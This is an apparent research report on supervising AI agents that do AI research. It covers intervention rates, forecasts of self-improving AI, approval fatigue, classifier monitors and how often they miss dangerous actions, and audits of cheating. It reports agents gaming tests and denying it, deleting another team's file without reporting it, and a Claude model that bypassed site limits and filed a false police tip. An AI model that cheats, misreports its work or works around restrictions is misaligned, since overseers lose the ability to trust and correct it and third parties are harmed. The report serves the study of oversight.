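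Projects have been growing quickly, as the usage records showed. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on how 56 people and their AI agents developed a language model of that name, gives another sign. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks. The paper warns against reading this as growing autonomy, because it means only that each human decision now affects more agent actions. If the number of steps per project also grew by a factor of 2.6, people were prompting the agents as many times per project as before.

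OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, which allows a rough estimate of how many interventions a project needs. If interventions occur at random with an average of m per task, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), which exceeds a half when m is above 0.69. A project of ten such tasks would therefore need about seven interventions or more.

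The simple formula assumes that agents never correct themselves. If an agent fixes a share r of its own mistakes, the number of interventions is

I = n × q × (1 − r)

An agent that makes ten mistakes and fixes nine needs only one intervention, so better recovery can reduce interventions as much as a tenfold drop in the error rate. At present, agents often need help to recover. The participants in *Atria Dawn* recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and agents had overcome it alone in only 23% of them. This probably understates how often agents recover, because people are more likely to remember the problems they had to deal with.

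*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzed 95 failed runs and found that the median error was introduced 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from errors. Still, it suggests that a single early intervention could rescue many runs.

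In an example from the same paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Almost every step after the mistake was harmless, and anyone who had glanced at the log could have corrected the agent.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

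The formula also assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point. Ord made a similar assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where the chance of completing a task depends on its length t and the agent's time horizon h:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, meaning that it completes half of its 12-hour tasks, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. METR measured a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

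Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, which would mean that long projects need fewer interventions than the formula predicts. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose agents fail at 1% of steps on half of their tasks and at 0.1% on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 0.55%. After 100 steps, most of the hard runs have failed and most of the easy ones are still going. The average for the surviving runs is therefore 0.36%, even though the rate within each task stayed constant.

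Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations. When Zhao did this analysis with METR's data, the results on an older set of tasks suggested that five leading models' failure rate does not fall and may rise. But this finding depends on several assumptions, and on the newer tasks it changes with how METR obtained the human times. A project ten times as long could therefore need either fewer or more than ten times as many interventions.

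### The time people take

The other calculation uses Amdahl's law, discussed earlier with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even if AI does its share of the work instantly, a project can go at most five times as fast if people must do a fifth of the work, and at most twenty times as fast if they must do a twentieth.

The closer a laboratory gets to this limit, the more it gains from cutting the human work. For example, a project might take 100 days, 20 of which are human work that everything else has to wait for.

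| Speed of the AI's part | Total time | Human share of the time | Time saved by halving the human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | 20% | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 28 days | 71% | 36% |
| 100 times as fast | 20.8 days | 96% | 48% |

If a project includes twenty days of human work, halving that work saves ten days. This is a small share of the project while the AI's part is slow, but it nearly halves the project once the AI's part is fast. Amdahl's law applies equally to guidance and oversight, but oversight is easier to cut because an agent that gets less of it may do just as well on every measure the laboratory tracks. With less guidance, the agent may do visibly worse, which discourages the laboratory from cutting too much.

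This pressure is already visible. Many of the researchers who developed Atria Dawn let agents act without asking permission so that long runs would not stall. The paper concludes that convenience, rather than a deliberate decision about authority, determined what the agents could do. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which expects that people will eventually stop writing code and only review it.

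The calculation is too simple in some respects. People can use AI to review work faster, and several people can review different parts at once. Computing power may also be scarcer than human time. If a training run takes a month, a day of checking beforehand adds little delay. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much AI speeds up a field and finds that the speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where experiments are quick and cheap, which is also where agents can do the most damage before anyone checks their work.

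### Three futures

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes three ways the trend could continue. One is that progress might stall, either because more data and computing power can't produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark consider this unlikely, since every capability they can measure has kept improving.

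They think it more likely that AI will do most AI development while people continue to set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If those numbers were right, each person would be responsible for the work of at least 100 people and could examine only a small part of it.

In the most extreme future, AI systems design and build their own successors, and how fast they do so depends mainly on computing power. Favaro and Clark expect that people would then mostly work on oversight, validation and verification. People would give the systems almost no guidance.

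Which of these futures occurs depends largely on whether models can acquire research judgment. Favaro and Clark suggest that AI may eventually learn it, as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. They also argue that AI may not need much of it. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that Claude does well.

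The comparison with jokes is suggestive, but it only includes skills that models did learn, so it can't show how likely they are to learn the next one. Models also have much less to learn from when choosing research directions, because finding out whether a direction was worthwhile can take years, while judging a joke takes seconds. The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's test of next steps, described earlier, in which models got better at avoiding researchers' mistakes but rarely improved on their good decisions. Favaro and Clark themselves say it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgment.

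### Forecasts with dates

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already put a number on the most extreme future in May. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. For 2027 the figure was 30%. If that means by the end of 2027, Clark saw a chance of roughly 43% that it will happen in 2028 if it hasn't happened before:

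(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.43

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described the system as one that a person could tell to make a better version of itself.

The forecast relies on public evidence, much of it from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to do better on standard tests. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions of the models trained by people at leading companies. Clark infers that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, and that most progress in the field comes from engineering.

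Clark was less sure about creativity and gave this as the reason for expecting 2028 rather than 2027. At the time, AI had produced few striking ideas of its own, even in mathematics. The ten results OpenAI announced in August weaken this doubt for mathematics, but less so for research where a program can't check the answers.

One strength of the forecast is that Clark said what it would mean if the forecast were wrong. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. A weakness is that the evidence comes almost entirely from automatically scored tasks. The forecast and Anthropic's essay also share an author, so their agreement isn't independent support.

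Others have given dates for similar but not identical events.

| Source | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | "Plausibly" by the end of 2027 |

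OpenAI's date is a goal, not a probability, and it still includes human supervision. In September, the company announced that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. The estimate Mowshowitz quotes extends a trend in Anthropic's internal data, so it assumes that the last parts of the work will be no harder to automate than the earlier parts.

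None of these forecasts gives a date when people could safely stop checking. A model might be able to train its successor in 2028 while people still need months to find out whether the successor is safe to use.

### What scored tasks leave out

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the shadow evaluations, are much more sceptical. They accept that agents will make rapid progress where success is easy to verify, such as making existing AI systems faster and cheaper. But they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole. Open-ended research requires agents to abandon failing approaches and recognise promising ones, and the agents in those evaluations did neither.

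They add that solving this problem might only expose the next one. Before companies began training models on large numbers of simulated tasks, few people saw the supply of good simulated tasks as a bottleneck. Data from slow real-world experiments could become another. By Amdahl's law, speeding up half of the work a hundredfold would make the whole only about twice as fast.

They acknowledge that nobody knows whether AI progress depends on the kind of research the agents failed at. It may not if Clark is right that the field advances mainly through engineering. Two rejected papers are also weak evidence for what models will do in 2028.

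CSET's January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI* describes a split among observers. Some see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary use of tools within human-driven work. Both sides largely agree on what agents can do now, and disagree mostly about how much of AI research people can turn into tasks with a score. A useful test would be to work out how many of the improvements behind a recent model an agent could have found by optimising a measure that existed beforehand. Only the companies have the records to do this.

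### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a position between these two. Both work at METR. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

R = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples with that money. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

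Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as a person (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

| Amount spent | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 61% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% |

The agent is far ahead at first, then stops improving, and people overtake it. This resembles the result on RE-Bench, where agents led after two hours and experts led after 32. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units on agents and the rest on people. A better model has a higher limit, so it makes another quick gain before it stalls too. People become less necessary just after each release and more necessary again once the agents have used up the easy improvements.

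Cunningham and Shetty support the model with evidence from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human contribution, the Muon optimizer, cut training time by 21%. Two improvements made with AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. In spring, they estimated that agents could make as much progress on such a problem as an expert would in a week, although another passage in the same note puts it at around a month. Running the agent again would not add a second week of progress, because the first run would already have found the easy improvements.

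The stalls might never appear in overall statistics, because companies keep releasing new models and improving scaffolds, and human discoveries give agents new things to optimise. A smooth trend is therefore compatible with the model that predicts stalls, so outsiders would find that model hard to refute. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no strong diminishing returns in its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A more direct test would be to keep one agent working on a heavily optimised problem and measure whether its gains stop.

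The basic version also assumes that people can reach every apple. The attack on HAWK, which experts had missed during two years of review, suggests that agents now find some results that people overlook. If so, people and agents may each reach some apples that the other cannot, and a laboratory would need both for longer than the basic version implies.

The same model can produce runaway progress. Agents that work on AI research improve the next generation of agents, so what matters is how much each improvement contributes to the next. If every doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to another 0.8 doublings, the total from one initial doubling is

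1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5

and progress stops unless people add something new. If it leads to 1.2 doublings, each round is larger than the last and the process sustains itself without people. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this number.

### The case for keeping people in the work

The developers of Atria Dawn recorded who proposed each decision and who made it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals. Agents often proposed the methods, but they proposed only 16.9% of the goals. When work got stuck, people mostly helped by supplying context or diagnosing the problem, and almost never took over the task.

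*Atria Dawn* gives two reasons why human help remained necessary. First, agents that share the same training tend to have the same blind spots, so running more of them produces more attempts but not many more ideas. Second, while researchers carry lessons from a failed run into their next project, what an agent learned stayed in that session or its records, so people had to make similar diagnoses again in later tasks. However, the paper doesn't treat the ability to anticipate what will work as a permanent human advantage.

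The percentages show who made the decisions, but not whether the person chose better than the agent would have. Participants also reported many of the decisions themselves. Someone who accepts an agent's suggestion counts as making the final choice, however little they thought about it. The paper warns that human involvement could become a "placebo" in this way.

Supporters of human-guided research want people to steer exploratory research while it is under way instead of only reviewing the result. In open-ended work, one unnoticed mistake can invalidate everything that follows. A reviewer who sees only the final report would also have to work out which directions the agent ignored. Supporters fear that if nobody develops good ways to guide agents, companies will see human involvement as a delay and eliminate it.

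One objection to keeping people involved is that a laboratory that does so may lose to one that doesn't. Tools built around the weaknesses of current models may also be obsolete within a year. Supporters of human involvement answer that no laboratory would let even a very talented human researcher work for months without discussing the direction. This is a good argument for occasional conversations about goals but a weaker one for detailed guidance, because frequent steering would make the research worse if the agent made better decisions than its supervisor.

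### Why fewer corrections may hide more serious errors

The strongest reason to expect oversight to remain important applies even if agents don't need help. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which agents take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

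Some arguments concern tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People can judge some things well without clear criteria, such as whether a picture shows a bus. They are much worse at judging whether a model that is honest in a test will also be honest when the stakes are high. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for this, because they cannot safely find out by putting a model in a position to do serious harm.

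Training agents on human approval can make this problem worse, because the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. Better training then removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others. Reviewers now make 8 corrections instead of 80, so the agent appears to need far less help. But the 20 hidden errors remain, and their share of all errors has risen from 20% to 71%. A laboratory that used the number of corrections to decide how much oversight it needed would reduce oversight when its reviewers were missing most of the errors.

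The numbers are invented, and training might remove hidden errors too. But Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect trouble. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name from which a model can work out that it is in a safety test. They may also produce more work than people can read carefully, and eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

The blind spots that agents share also make it harder to combine their results. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if every study relies on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in twenty. Even if each paper described its own results accurately, a reviewer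 who checked them one at a time would be far too confident that the model is safe.

In most fields, later work exposes such errors. The faults missed during the Bun rewrite, for example, appeared when people used the program, and the team fixed them. In alignment research, correction may come too late, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. Errors could also accumulate if each model helps to build the next. Clark calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate per generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500, assuming that nobody corrects the errors.

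Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for this kind of work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but this is difficult to confirm without being able to judge the harder task. The other is to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Some of the parts may still be hard to judge, and someone has to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

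They support their case with argument rather than measurement, and human research also contains undetected errors. Their examples of current models cheating or overstating what they had done are necessarily ones that somebody caught. They propose several ways to get better evidence. In one, people without specialist knowledge would supervise agents on problems that experts can judge reliably. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them using its own AI.

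## How well people supervise agents

Most forecasts of how much supervision agents will need assume that a supervisor who is watching will notice when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*, which examined operators in highly automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers had automated as much as they could and left a person to monitor the controls and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge argued that automation had made both tasks harder.

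### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't keep them attentive, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

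Operators also lose skill when they only monitor. An experienced operator can change the state of a plant with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced one does, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. The first people to monitor automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were relying on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

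Operators also need to know what has been happening. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that people who use coding agents can also stop practicing a skill and lose track of their work. In Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself, one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Two remarks don't show how common these experiences are.

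A research agent is easier to supervise than an aircraft in one respect, because a person can usually stop it and spend an afternoon working out what went wrong. But someone first has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The agents in the Bun rewrite did something similar when they put empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors.

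The most basic difficulty arises when the machine is better at the task than the person supervising it. Bainbridge called the supervisor's task impossible in this case, because the supervisor can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

As a machine makes fewer errors, its supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. The number of errors that get through is

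missed errors = errors × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors in a month and its supervisor catches 90 of them. A newer agent makes only 12, but the supervisor has grown used to seeing nothing wrong and catches 2. Ten errors get through in both cases. This is an extreme example. If the supervisor had caught only 30 of the original 100, the newer agent would be a large improvement even with nobody watching, because 12 errors would get through instead of 70. Inattention can cancel much of the benefit of a better agent, but mainly where supervision was good to begin with. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

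### Clicking "approve"

The best recent evidence on how attentively people supervise agents comes from permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve exactly that share. The rate may also have risen because newer models ask to do fewer unwise things. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which may mean that they scrutinise plans more closely than requests, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

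To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. Older research on monitoring would predict this pattern, with attention falling as harmless requests pile up.

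The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default. Even so, if people were three times as likely to reject such commands in their own projects, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

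Many permission requests never reach a person. In June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and 43% had rules so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, but they do so only when they notice a problem while it works. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber concludes that approving each action is not a reliable primary safeguard at scale.

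### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic responded by giving most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. According to Anthropic, actions that change nothing, such as reading files, don't need a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project without one, since people can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks everything else, such as commands that affect other systems.

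The check has two stages: a fast filter blocks any action that might be unsafe, then the classifier reasons about the blocked actions more carefully and releases those it considers safe. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

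In Anthropic's initial tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

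The classifier did much better than people on the planted commands. Anthropic reports that it blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so differences in the users or their tasks could account for some of the gap.

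The classifier has also stopped serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to run commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves. It had earlier acknowledged that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every request.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, changed its approvals for the same reason. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before it decides, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. Previously, about 40% of actions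 were blocked at some of Cursor's business customers. The new system interrupts people much less, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it catches.

The software developer Simon Willison, quoted by Resilient Cyber, distrusts AI-based defences against malicious instructions because they don't behave the same way every time. He prefers a sandbox that strictly limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies, because a person who sees almost no requests is unlikely to notice that the classifier has started to miss things. Anthropic's original classifier was a Claude model, so it could share blind spots with the agent it was checking.

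For research, a larger limitation is that these systems check for dangerous actions, not bad science. The agent described at the start of this report changed the number of samples in its own evaluation by editing a file in its project. Under Anthropic's rules, that edit would not reach the classifier. Safer automatic approval lets a laboratory leave an agent running, but somebody still has to examine what it produces. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, uses Claude Code's automatic approval to run research agents overnight and has people review the resulting code in the morning.

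### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing finished work avoids the stream of small decisions, but there is now much more of that work to review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But they better reflect how much reviewers have to read, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

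Engineers now produce about eight times as much code as in 2024, so if their colleagues spent an hour a day reviewing it then, the same care would take eight hours now. Reviewers can read faster, let changes wait, or leave part of the work to an AI reviewer, although Anthropic's would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people, but even if it is, eight times as much code would contain about eight times as many faults.

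Automatic tests can't fully replace human review. In a March 2026 study in its *Notes*, METR examined agents' work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real open-source software and pass if the project's tests succeed. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

An agent that passes 70% of the tasks would therefore produce acceptable fixes for only about 35%. Some of the rejected fixes may still work, because maintainers may also reject code that is hard to read or doesn't suit the rest of the project. But a laboratory that merged everything that passed its tests would accept a lot of work that people who knew the code would have sent back. METR concludes that benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are without human feedback or further effort to improve their work.

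The study also shows the value of reviewers who know the software well. Maintainers usually get that knowledge by writing and repairing the code themselves, which future reviewers may rarely do if agents take over most of this work.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Reading an agent's summary instead of its work saves time, but it is only safe if the agent reports its shortcuts and failures. Tests show that many agents take shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat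 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A supervisor who saw only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

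The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates may also be higher in real work if models behave better when they suspect a test. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the environment looks fake.

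Still, the differences between models are far too large to be noise, and they matter for supervision. A person who checks a few runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash will soon find cheating. With GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who reads 100 runs has a 45% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

A laboratory that runs 10,000 similar tasks would still expect about 80 cases of cheating. Because the best models cheat least often, their supervisors get the least practice at spotting it and have the strongest reason to stop looking.

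Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

People find more cheating when they look more closely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, agents had cheated in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Without the audit, the models would have seemed to solve 41.5% of the tasks, but they properly solved only 26.1%. Two earlier audits of the same kind of task had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits used different models and measures, so closer reading may not explain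 the whole difference. Strict instructions with a warning that cheaters would fail reduced cheating considerably but did not stop it.

Catching one agent's cheat may not stop its teammates from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, and in experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no examples to copy: 70% did so, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

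This matters for research agents because many of the systems described earlier let agents share results in a forum. A supervisor who rejects one bad submission but leaves it where other agents can read it may have to reject many more.

### Problems found months later

Problems can go unnoticed for a long time even at a company that looks for them, as incidents at Anthropic show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

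Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three of the cases. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

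People could not have done this search by hand. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 8 million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people. Even the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed would have taken more than 75 people a year. Oversight on this scale has to rely on AI, and people can check only a small sample of its judgments. Anthropic found the fourth case because it looked again while preparing records for an outside organisation.

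On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a further set of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and worked around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

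The company described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. People want persistence from an agent that has to work alone for days, and the shadow evaluations failed partly because the agents gave up on difficult approaches too early. A developer that trains agents to keep trying therefore also has to train them to recognise which obstacles they must not get around.

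The best-documented case involved a less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about a case. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover this for more than two months. The company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

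The police had not noticed either. When they checked, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The spam label prevented any harm, but it was not designed to supervise Claude. Nobody needed to guide Haiku 4.5 through the task, so an intervention log would have shown no problems.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make Claude less likely to bypass site limits, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). That restriction works even when nobody is watching, but it prevents Anthropic from testing how its agents behave on the live web.

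## What meaningful oversight could consist of once agents need little guidance

Cutting off an agent's web access protects other people's websites even when nobody is watching, but it can't show whether the agent's research is right, so someone still has to judge that. Once agents need little guidance, a supervisor's main job is to decide whether to believe their work and let others use it. Supervisors need more than a job title to be able to do this.

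### Five conditions

Governments often require a person to oversee an automated system. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people often can't. These policies may even do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let the agency and the seller blame the overseer for the system's errors.

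The EU's AI Act is more specific about what an overseer needs. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, notice anomalies, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also understand the system's limitations and be aware of people's tendency to rely on it too much. According to the European Commission, organisations that use such systems should assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

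Overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green points out in a comment quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Article 14 doesn't mention time. Together, the law and Green's criticism suggest five conditions for meaningful oversight.

| Condition | Basis | What it means for a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Article 14 | The overseer can see logs, failed runs and changed settings as well as the final report |
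| Understanding | Article 14 | The overseer can tell whether the experiments support the claim |
| Time | Green | The overseer has the hours a proper check takes, before anyone relies on the result |
| Authority | Article 14 | The overseer can stop a run or block a publication |
| Effect | Green | Oversight sometimes changes the outcome, and somebody measures how often it misses a flaw |

A laboratory could meet the first four conditions and still have an overseer who never intervenes. Article 14 requires only that people be "enabled" to intervene. If they never do, the record will look the same whether the agent is excellent or the overseer isn't paying attention.

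To tell these apart, a laboratory can plant flaws, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into permission requests. Suppose it plants 20 flaws in its agents' work and reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%. If the same reviewers also caught six real flaws, the work probably contained about ten:

6 / 0.6 = 10

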